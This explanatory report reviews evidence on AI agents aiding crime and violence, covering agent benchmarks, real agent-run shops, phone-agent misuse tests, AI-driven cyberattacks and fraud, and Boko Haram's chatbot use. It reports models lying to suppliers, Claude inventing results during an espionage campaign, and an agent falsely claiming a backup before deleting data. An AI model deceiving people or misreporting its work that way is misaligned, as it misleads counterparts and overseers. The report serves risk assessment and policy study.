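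The current version is harder. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* starts agents with $500 and scores them on their bank balance after one simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the new complications, including adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

The latest models handle all this well. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and its GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Grok 4.7 made $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had made $35. Newer models don't always do better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor's $11,182. A simulated year of ordering and bookkeeping with GPT-6 Sol cost only about $104 in fees.

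Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to their suppliers, for example about what another supplier charged, and in one run a supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still had the highest balance, so an agent does not need to deceive suppliers to do well at this task.

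The simulated goods are items such as soft drinks and chocolate bars. A supplier might haggle over their price but would have no reason to ask why the customer wanted them.

### Real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an early test with real goods, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

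The shop did better after Anthropic and Andon Labs installed newer models and better scaffolding, according to Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025). The agent could now see what it had paid for its stock and use a browser to compare suppliers. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. By the end of this phase, the shop rarely made a weekly loss.

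Adding a second agent as chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the second was a poor check on the first.

People could still talk the agents into bad deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that at a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. That agent also spent its money on a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. An agent buying for a criminal would face fewer people trying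 to trick it for fun, but a dishonest seller might persuade it to pay for goods that never arrive.

Neither phase of Project Vend tested whether an agent could complete a purchase alone. In the second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would have to ask a person before buying anything. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents on the seven machines the company had installed by then chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but could ask its staff for help with ordering and restocking.

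Within a year, Andon Labs went from the office experiment to agent-run shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

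People still do the physical work at the San Francisco store. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and filling the shelves. Slashdot reported that by September the shop was short of customers and losing money fast, although PYMNTS had reported a boom at the Stockholm café in May.

Agents had the least help in the newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lists 15 online businesses that agents invented and ran. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses started on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 each. Andon Labs supplied a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and a browser, and allowed no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made only 12 sales. The five run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least,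 an average of $89, but sold nothing. That model also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which is an obstacle to opening accounts.

Three days is a short time to find customers, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers. Profit is also a poor measure of an agent's ability to buy things. A shop that orders too much stock loses money, but the stock still arrives, and a plotter wouldn't need to resell it. In that respect, the losses understate how much an agent could help with procurement. But procurement would be harder for a plotter than it was in the experiments, where a legitimate company supplied the money, the accounts and the lease.

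### Misuse tasks on a phone

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a phone would carry out misuse when a user plainly asked for it. Its 144 tasks are based on officially reported violations of six laws and regulations. Harassment and abuse made up 38% of the tasks, and false information another 18%. The paper defines misuse broadly enough to include some posts that would be lawful in many countries, such as arguments against marriage.

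Nine agents worked through recorded screens for all 144 tasks. An agent failed a task if even one step differed from the recording, so the best agent completed only 53.5%. Five agents then tried 50 of the tasks on a real phone with real apps. A person approved every step, and the researchers blocked the final harmful action, such as sending a message.

Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the live tasks. The fifth, which used GPT-5.4, completed 6%, largely because it refused 76% of them. Two of the other agents never refused, and the remaining two refused at most 20% of the tasks. These models are no longer the newest, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to what current models would refuse.

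Online fraud was the easiest category for almost every agent in the recorded test. Sun and colleagues explain that many of the fraud tasks were made up of ordinary steps, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Unfair competition, which includes manipulating reviews and reporting rivals in bulk, was the hardest for most agents because its menus were more complicated. The ranking therefore reflects how hard the apps are to operate. The test did not measure whether victims would believe the messages and pay, which real fraud also requires.

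Completing a task in an app is limited evidence that an agent could carry out a real scheme. Nobody replied to the blocked messages, and no platform could remove a post or suspend an account afterwards. The agents also started with a working phone that already had the apps installed. The live tasks took a person an average of only 78 seconds each by hand, so the test covers single steps, not the long projects that time horizons are meant to measure.

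Illegal or regulated activities, including restricted purchases, made up only about 5% of the 144 tasks, or roughly eight. The high completion rates in the live test are therefore mostly for posting and messaging. In a separate case study, agents placed and paid for orders after the researchers had enabled payment without a password. The incident in the paper's title came from this case study. It shows that an agent may deceive a professional whose approval it needs, but one case can't show how often that would work.

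### A procurement manager's back office

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One account belonged to a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was trying to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

Claude and browser agents did much of the office work. They collected prices for about 40 items per tender, combined spreadsheets and updated project records. The manager also used Claude to look for suppliers, write to them in three languages and draft tender documents. Anthropic concludes that the system completely automated a workflow that would otherwise have required a lot of manual work from a procurement clerk.

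The manager's main difficulty was that European trade controls blocked direct supply of some goods. The manager used Claude to help plan how to evade them, which went beyond paperwork. But other companies still had to agree to sell and ship the goods, and Anthropic mostly describes what the manager tried to buy, not what arrived. The manager also had an employer, customers and experience of the trade, so while the case is good evidence that agents can replace a clerk, it is weak evidence that they can turn a novice into a buyer whom suppliers trust.

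In a second case, an editor of defence intelligence publications in China used Claude to study the suppliers behind a foreign weapons technology, including who owned them. This kind of research comes before buying, but Anthropic does not report that the editor bought anything.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common this use is. It also says procurement is particularly hard to identify because each request for a quote or a supplier's details looks mundane.

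### Clerical, legal and social barriers to buying

These experiments and cases suggest that procurement combines three barriers, which agents lower to different degrees.

| Barrier | Examples | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Finding sellers, comparing prices, placing orders, tracking deliveries | Most of the work |
| Legal | Licences, identity and age checks, export controls | Prepare forms, but not qualify for a licence |
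| Social | A seller's doubts, references, an established relationship | Write plausible messages, but not supply a real trading history |

The evidence for clerical help is strong. Agents can manage a simulated supply chain for a year, and in the Moscow case they did similar work for a real buyer.

Licences and identity checks depend on facts about the buyer. An agent can fill in an application, but it can't give its user the qualifications, premises or clean record that the law requires. If the seller confirms a licence with the issuing authority, the requirement remains a barrier however good the agent is. A form that relies on the buyer's own statements adds little beyond extra paperwork.

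Sellers' suspicion falls in between. An agent can answer a seller's questions promptly and politely, and in Vending-Bench some agents invented facts that helped them bargain. It can also contact more sellers than a person would have time for. If each seller has an independent 5% chance of accepting an unknown customer, 10 enquiries give a 40% chance of at least one acceptance and 50 give a 92% chance, though every enquiry also gives a seller the chance to alert the authorities. If every seller must confirm the same licence, an unlicensed buyer gains nothing by contacting more of them. Rules that all sellers apply are therefore likely to stop agents more reliably than each seller's own judgment.

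Governments and companies could add checks on the agents themselves. Stein suggests requiring a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers and legal registrations. Stein also notes proposals for agent IDs, which would help websites tell agents from people. Authentication would stop an agent from acting without its user's knowledge, but it would do less to stop a user who wants the purchase, unless it also verified the user's identity.

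AI companies could also screen requests before an agent acts on them. Sun and colleagues tried this with a small model, which caught all 144 misuse tasks but flagged 11% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were misuse, the model would raise about 111 false alarms for each real case. It would probably miss much of the Moscow manager's work, since a request for a quote contains nothing obviously harmful. No company can screen the requests of someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

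How much an agent helps with procurement therefore depends on what a scheme requires. Failure to get a weapon stopped only a minority of known US plots, so plotters often had little need of help with buying. A scheme that requires many purchases involves much more clerical work, and an agent could save its user weeks. But if one of 40 items requires a licence that the user can't get, the scheme can't go ahead, even if the agent orders the other 39 in a day.

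## What do cybercrime and online fraud show?

A cybercriminal needs no licence, lorry or rented room, so an agent can do a larger share of the work than it could in a physical scheme. In some cases that AI and security companies have described since 2025, agents did nearly all the work, though people still chose the victims, checked the results and tried to turn stolen data into money.

These cases are stronger evidence that agents can replace helpers than that they can replace technical skill. One person can now run a campaign that used to need a team, but several of the people in the best-documented cases already knew how to break into computer networks.

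### The 2025 cases

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The person supplied the goal and written instructions. Claude did much of the work of breaking in and helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions. By Anthropic's account, only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also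 overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

False reports like these reduce the labour an agent saves. Someone who does only 10% of the work can run ten operations in the time one used to take. If checking the agent's claims adds another 10%, they can run only five.

### The operations of 2026

The operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 were often larger, and agents worked on many victims at once.

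| Operation | What agents did | What people did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations | Maintained the group's software, ran its phishing and sorted stolen data | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions | No major failure reported |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Did nearly all the work in a theft affecting more than 40 companies in 34 hours | Set general goals and made extortion demands | One operator left parts of their own system exposed |
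| Espionage against about 50 organisations by a Chinese group that included two students | Looked for weaknesses and collected information while their users were away | Developed the system and took part in break-ins | Anthropic describes successful access at only three targets |
| A lone activist's campaign against 42 political and related organisations | Explored targets, reviewed code and checked findings | Chose the targets and published stolen data | The activist got inside about a third of them |
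| A Russian-speaking thief's attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Ran many break-in attempts in parallel | Set the scope of each attack | Every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |

None of these operations depended on a method new to defenders. Anthropic argues that the change is economic, because agents now do the exploration, tool-building and data processing that only well-funded groups could once afford.

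The Chinese group's agents also saved their targets, progress and standing instructions, so each session could continue from where the last one stopped. Carrying work over between sessions is a large part of sustained execution, and time horizons measure little of it.

Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The company picked these cases, like its procurement cases, because they were unusual.

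The thief broke into one AI vendor and then repeated the approach against about 30 companies, but more than a dozen attempts to reach the unreleased model failed. Being able to repeat an attack easily helps an attacker find a weak victim among many, but it helps much less against a single well-protected target.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random even among banned accounts. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

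The score adds the threat that the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. If Guru and colleagues had multiplied these parts, a zero on any of them would have made the whole score zero, even for someone who had built harmful software but had no known victim. Because the parts are added, the score ranks how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't provide the probabilities for a chain of stages.

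Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%. Most people still used Claude more to prepare attacks than to conduct them. About 69% used it to help develop tools, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

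Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques a person used was no better a predictor. Access to an agent was no better either, since 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and people who used only the chatbot had similar scores.

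Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, which means building scaffolding that lets an agent link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Their main example is the espionage campaign of November 2025, which scored 100 for risk. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. Orchestration is largely planning, scheduling and coordination. If the conclusion is right, project management now matters more than technical skill in this kind of crime, and software can do much of that management.

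### How good is the evidence for orchestration?

The study did not measure orchestration directly because, as Guru and colleagues point out, MITRE ATT&CK has no category for it. Their conclusion rests on one campaign and on the failure of other measures to explain the scores. That campaign had state backing, and the people who built its scaffolding may have been highly skilled. If they were, the orchestration was partly a sign of their skill.

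Some of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated. Moving through a network carries one of the highest risk weights, so people who used Claude for it would tend to score higher whatever else they did. The score also measures concern rather than success, so its weak link to skill doesn't show how much skill affects success. A skilled attacker and a novice could make equally alarming requests and get very different results.

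The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, which could also hide the importance of skill. Anthropic may never investigate an unskilled person who asks for nothing alarming. The unskilled people in the data would then mostly be those who made alarming requests, and they would resemble skilled attackers more than unskilled people generally do. The sample would also miss skilled attackers who hid their purpose or used another company's model.

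Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because if the mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the same rise.

### An extortion scheme that couldn't restore the data

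In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published an account of what it considers the first ransomware operation run by a language model. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The agent used no new methods, but *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that it issued more than 600 distinct sets of commands and, after one failed login, found and fixed the fault in 31 seconds.

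Clark clarified that a person had chosen the operation's victim, set up its infrastructure and found the first login details, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

The technical work succeeded, but the extortion was badly flawed. The agent locked the victim's data and deleted the originals without saving the key, so paying could not have recovered anything. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, and Clark can't tell whether the agent made it up or the operator controlled it. The agent's code contained a note that it had backed up the databases it was about to delete, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

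*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), from another security company, Expel, is sceptical and argues that an apparently unskilled person was still directing the model. If so, the case is a fair test of what an agent does for a novice. The agent got the operator through technical work that used to take expertise, but then made mistakes that an experienced extortionist would probably have caught.

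The victim lost the data despite the agent's mistakes. An attacker who wanted money needed a working key and a way to get paid. The mistakes would not have hindered an attacker who only wanted to cause damage, because that required neither.

### Warnings from outside Anthropic

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about an agent platform that criminals had been using since at least August. Its developer had released it for authorised security testing. According to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the user sets a goal in ordinary language, and a group of specialised agents pursues it with little further help. Some break-ins went from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours. The FBI says that small groups can now run several campaigns at once, and that people with minimal expertise can carry out complex ones.

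This weakens the idea that orchestration will keep separating dangerous attackers from the rest. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues expected attackers to differ increasingly in the scaffolding they could build, but by the autumn anyone could download working scaffolding. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies were still circulating. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined, so a study of Claude accounts would miss much of this activity.

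The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes the platform as one example of a wider shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's announcement named no culprits and reported no arrests, so outsiders can't check how much expertise the attackers had.

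Other analysts put more weight on skill. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* concludes from a different campaign that AI makes attackers more efficient at scale but does not replace technical ability. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that attackers mostly used AI to work faster, and rarely for new kinds of attack. These findings are compatible with the FBI's, because an attacker who can try thousands of poorly protected systems may need little skill, while one who must get into a particular well-defended system may still need a lot.

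### Estimates from risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates expected yearly losses with and without AI in nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected losses. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios.

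The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimates assumed that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. The 2026 cases suggest that this assumption was too cautious, since one activist pursued 42 organisations and one thief attacked about 30 companies in four days. But these attackers were probably exceptional, since Anthropic wrote about them.

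Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating various cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They estimated much larger increases in losses than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. AI appeared to reduce losses in two scenarios, but this may partly be because the model tended to give narrower ranges than the original data supported. The paper presents its figures as illustrations and advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

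### A dating service staffed by software

Fraud often takes a lot of conversation, so it is a good place to look for ways AI might save labour. A Chinese app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to keep matching and sending messages. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personalities talking to at least 25,000 people.

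Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. Matching that would take about 175 people working every day, if each wrote one message every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. This only roughly estimates the labour saved, because the studio might not have run such a large service if it had needed to hire people.

The agents took over the conversation but could not appear on video when a user asked to see someone. The studio still recruited real people, about one for every three AI personalities, to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the service was genuine. A second AI model suggested replies for these staff, so even they did little writing.

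Anthropic does not say how much money users lost. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. These figures show that fraud involving AI is common and costly, but not how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

Saving labour does not guarantee that a scheme will succeed, even online. Anthropic also describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little response from real readers.

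### From computer networks to physical schemes

Agents that break into networks get quick feedback, much as coding agents do. In a physical scheme, by contrast, a test can take weeks to prepare and may reveal only that something went wrong. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a weapons group in Yemen whose rocket test appears to have failed even though Claude had helped with the software.

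Failures also cost more in the physical world. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure ends the scheme with probability *a*, for example because the police arrest the attacker. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The table uses invented figures for a scheme in which failures are almost free and one in which half of them are final.

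| Chance of success per attempt | 1% of failures end the scheme | 50% of failures end the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 33% |
| 40% | 99% | 57% |

If a failed attempt has almost no consequences, repeated attempts are enough to succeed, and doubling the quality of each one makes little difference. Quality matters a great deal more if half of all failures end the scheme, because trying again is then often impossible. Agents owe much of their success in cybercrime to how easily they can retry, so the cyber cases probably overstate how much they could help with a physical scheme. Evidence about whether agents produce better plans is more relevant to physical schemes.

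Many cybercriminals can also choose whichever victims are easiest to attack. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of getting into any one organisation, it has a 98% chance of getting into at least one of 200. Someone determined to attack a particular building has only the 2% chance. Some physical attackers are flexible about their targets too, but they can't quickly try 200 of them.

Distance also protects cybercriminals. They can work from another country and never meet a victim, whereas someone has to carry out a physical attack in person. Hiring a stranger to do it brings back the risks of relying on other people. The dating studio gave its gig workers only harmless-looking tasks, such as sending messages and making video calls, but some jobs in a physical attack would be harder to disguise.

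Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory, which limits misuse, with the very low cost of using an existing AI model to attack computers. An agent that makes labour almost free changes a crime that consists mainly of labour much more than it changes a scheme whose main expenses are premises, equipment and materials.

The office work carries over best to physical schemes. Agents in the 2026 cases divided up tasks, kept records and resumed work after a break, all of which a physical scheme also needs. In the Moscow procurement case, agents did similar work for someone buying real goods. This evidence supports the weak claim for physical schemes, because a plotter using agents could do without some helpers. It gives little support to the strong claim, which would require agents to get past the physical stages as well.

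The comparison fails where computers control physical equipment. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals claimed they could remotely change the current in home electric-car chargers. If that was true, they could have caused physical effects with the quick feedback and easy retries of an ordinary cyberattack.

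## How have violent groups and lone actors used AI?

Violent groups and lone attackers have so far used AI mainly for advice. The most detailed evidence comes from former members of Boko Haram, who described asking chatbots about weapons, tactics and logistics and then doing the work themselves. AI agents have taken over skilled work in far fewer cases, the clearest of which involves a weapons group in Yemen.

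### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy studied both in *“God has helped us, and so will AI”*, published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the study is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

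The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her interviewees were former members whom she could reach and who came to trust her, so they may differ from those who stayed.

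ADF Magazine reports that the study's participants included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose last involvement was in 2024. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* adds that one person could describe the use of AI as late as 2025. So the study mostly covers chatbots that are now at least two years old.

### Training and AI units

Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign jihadist operatives came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards. Chow (2026) recounts in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that a former commander first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these workshops. JAS received training through different contacts.

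Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The units questioned several AI models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. Most ordinary fighters could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the ranks. Leaders limited access partly to keep control, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

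These units suggest that AI does not always replace accomplices. Boko Haram needed extra people to manage accounts, question the models and relay the answers, and any of them could later reveal what they knew. Juelich learned about the units from former members. Shapiro found the same trade-off between control and secrecy in other terrorist organisations.

HSToday notes that the extra organisation also helped the factions, because with these units their use of AI no longer depended on any one member's knowledge. A faction could lose a trained commander and keep the capability.

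Commanders learned to use AI in person from experienced users, which suggests that using it well depended partly on tacit knowledge. HSToday reports that this knowledge spread through the same channels that had long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics. Newer models may take less training to use, in which case a group starting today could manage with a smaller unit.

### What the fighters asked about

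Interviewees said that before operations, they asked chatbots how to identify captured equipment, fix weapons and improve explosives. During operations they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards they used chatbots to review what had gone wrong. They also used AI for logistics and to keep operations secret.

The clearest example of better planning comes from a former fighter who recalled sending 200 men into an attack in which 60 died. The fighter said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If smaller units work as well, a group needs to recruit and coordinate fewer people for each attack. But the commanders might have learned this from losing 60 men, even without AI.

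Juelich told AFP that jihadists had long learned from the internet and from experienced commanders. In her view, chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. This fills part of the gap Kenney found in written manuals.

Much of the help was mundane. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Juelich's description of AI as an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Examiner that her research had found the same pattern, and that AI can remove obstacles that have traditionally complicated terrorist operations. Safeguards are less likely to block this kind of help because, as ASIS International points out, a question about vehicle repair or logistics gives a model no obvious reason to refuse.

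The models sometimes refused requests about explosives and attack planning. Former members called the refusals manageable, and the study did not test whether current safeguards would work better.

ASIS International also quotes the study's argument that several small improvements can reinforce one another and make complex operations possible. The argument fits the chain of stages, but the interviews can't show how large the combined effect was. According to HSToday, the study neither measures the size of the benefit to Boko Haram nor argues that any of the group's attacks could not have happened without AI.

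Both factions' use of AI remained conventional. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Lack of means may not be the only reason. Kempkey and colleagues argue that groups with close ties to local people have a motive for restraint, because they could lose recruits, resources and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately.

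### The cost of crossing a trench

One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But in another episode in the study, ISWAP fighters who consulted AI still relied on trial and error. Defensive trenches had stopped their motorcycles from reaching a military base, so members asked AI how to make the long motorcycle jumps they had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight learned to make the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

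The advice cost almost nothing, but for each rider who succeeded, more than two people died while practising. If those 26 were the only people who trained, about 69% of them died. An organisation with hundreds of fighters can continue after such losses, but a lone actor facing the same odds would have had a 31% chance of surviving to attempt the attack.

The riders crossed the trenches in a later assault. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, provisionally identifies the assault as an attack on the town of Kukawa in November 2024. If that is right, Boko Haram still lost the battle, judging by a news headline from the time.

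### How reliable is the testimony?

People who remember a successful attack may credit AI when the success was due to the foreign trainers, experience or luck. Former members of an armed group may also exaggerate the role of technology and play down their own. Several of the 27 interviewees may have attended the same training session, so their accounts may not all be independent.

Some features of the study make its main findings more believable. Members of two rival factions, who had little reason to agree on a story, both described specialist units, restricted access and outside trainers. They also reported that the models had refused requests and that people had died in training, which someone trying to make AI sound impressive might have left out. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to show.

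The testimony is therefore good evidence that Boko Haram organised itself to use AI and asked it many practical questions, but much weaker evidence about results such as bigger explosions or fewer casualties. To check those results, researchers would need attack records from before and after the training.

### Plots in Europe and North America

Boko Haram had experienced commanders, weapons and outside support before it had AI. Plotters in Europe and North America often have none of these, so they are closer to the novice the strong claim describes.

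The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, examined twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, focuses on the practical side of plots, mainly in Europe and North America, so it excludes people who only made or spread propaganda with AI. ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in the two regions since the start of 2025.

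In late August 2026, police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" of the attack, but they have released few details, so it is unclear what AI contributed.

Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025, according to a summary of their work in Small Wars Journal. Plotters used AI to speed up learning, research and planning, to visualise scenarios and to get interactive guidance. DW reports similar uses, along with surveillance and propaganda, in cases from countries including the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Some of those plots led to deaths and damage, and others were foiled.

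Eleven plots in nearly two years is a small number. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States alone in 2025, though the two counts use different definitions. ICCT can include a plot only if someone has disclosed the use of AI, and DW notes that security agencies often do not release that information, so the true number is probably higher.

The rise in such cases is hard to interpret because it may show only that plotters, like other people, have started using chatbots. Suppose there are 50 plots a year and AI has no effect on any of them. If the share of plots in which someone consults a chatbot rises from 4% to 20%, the number of plots involving AI still rises from two to ten.

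A suspect's use of AI can also have little to do with carrying out the act. According to DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. Such records may be evidence of intent in court, but neither use would have helped someone start a fire.

### A weapons group in Yemen

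In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a weapons group in northern Yemen that used a coding agent for software work that would otherwise have required trained engineers. The group's rocket test appears to have failed, and Anthropic says the group did not field a working device.

This case comes closest to an agent replacing accomplices in a violent group, because one person can use the agent to do the work of several specialists.

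Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) helps to explain both the appeal and the limits of replacing engineers with an AI agent. In one set of tests, models wrote control software for simulated drones, received the results of each launch and revised the software. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 80% of launches in the easiest setting but only 20% across all nine settings. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, succeeded in less than 1%. A group that relied on an agent in this way would therefore depend heavily on which model it could use.

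Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for testing hardware that has to work reliably on a battlefield. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

The agent may have been useful even though the test failed, since experienced engineers also have failed tests. If the group could not have written the software without AI, the agent may have helped it complete several stages that would otherwise have stopped it, but if the group could have hired an engineer, the agent may have saved only money and time. Either way, the group already had the people and materials to attempt a physical test, which most lone actors would not have.

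### How common is the use of agents?

In May 2026, NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reviewed how terrorists might use agentic AI. The review, *Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), examines whether people use these tools to generate ideas, plan attacks or execute them. The researchers conclude that such use is rare so far, but expect it to grow because terrorists have adopted earlier technologies.

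Their broad definition of agentic AI includes systems that pursue goals or learn, as well as "reflex" systems, which in computer science usually means software that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. So harmful use of agents that can manage a long project is presumably rarer still.

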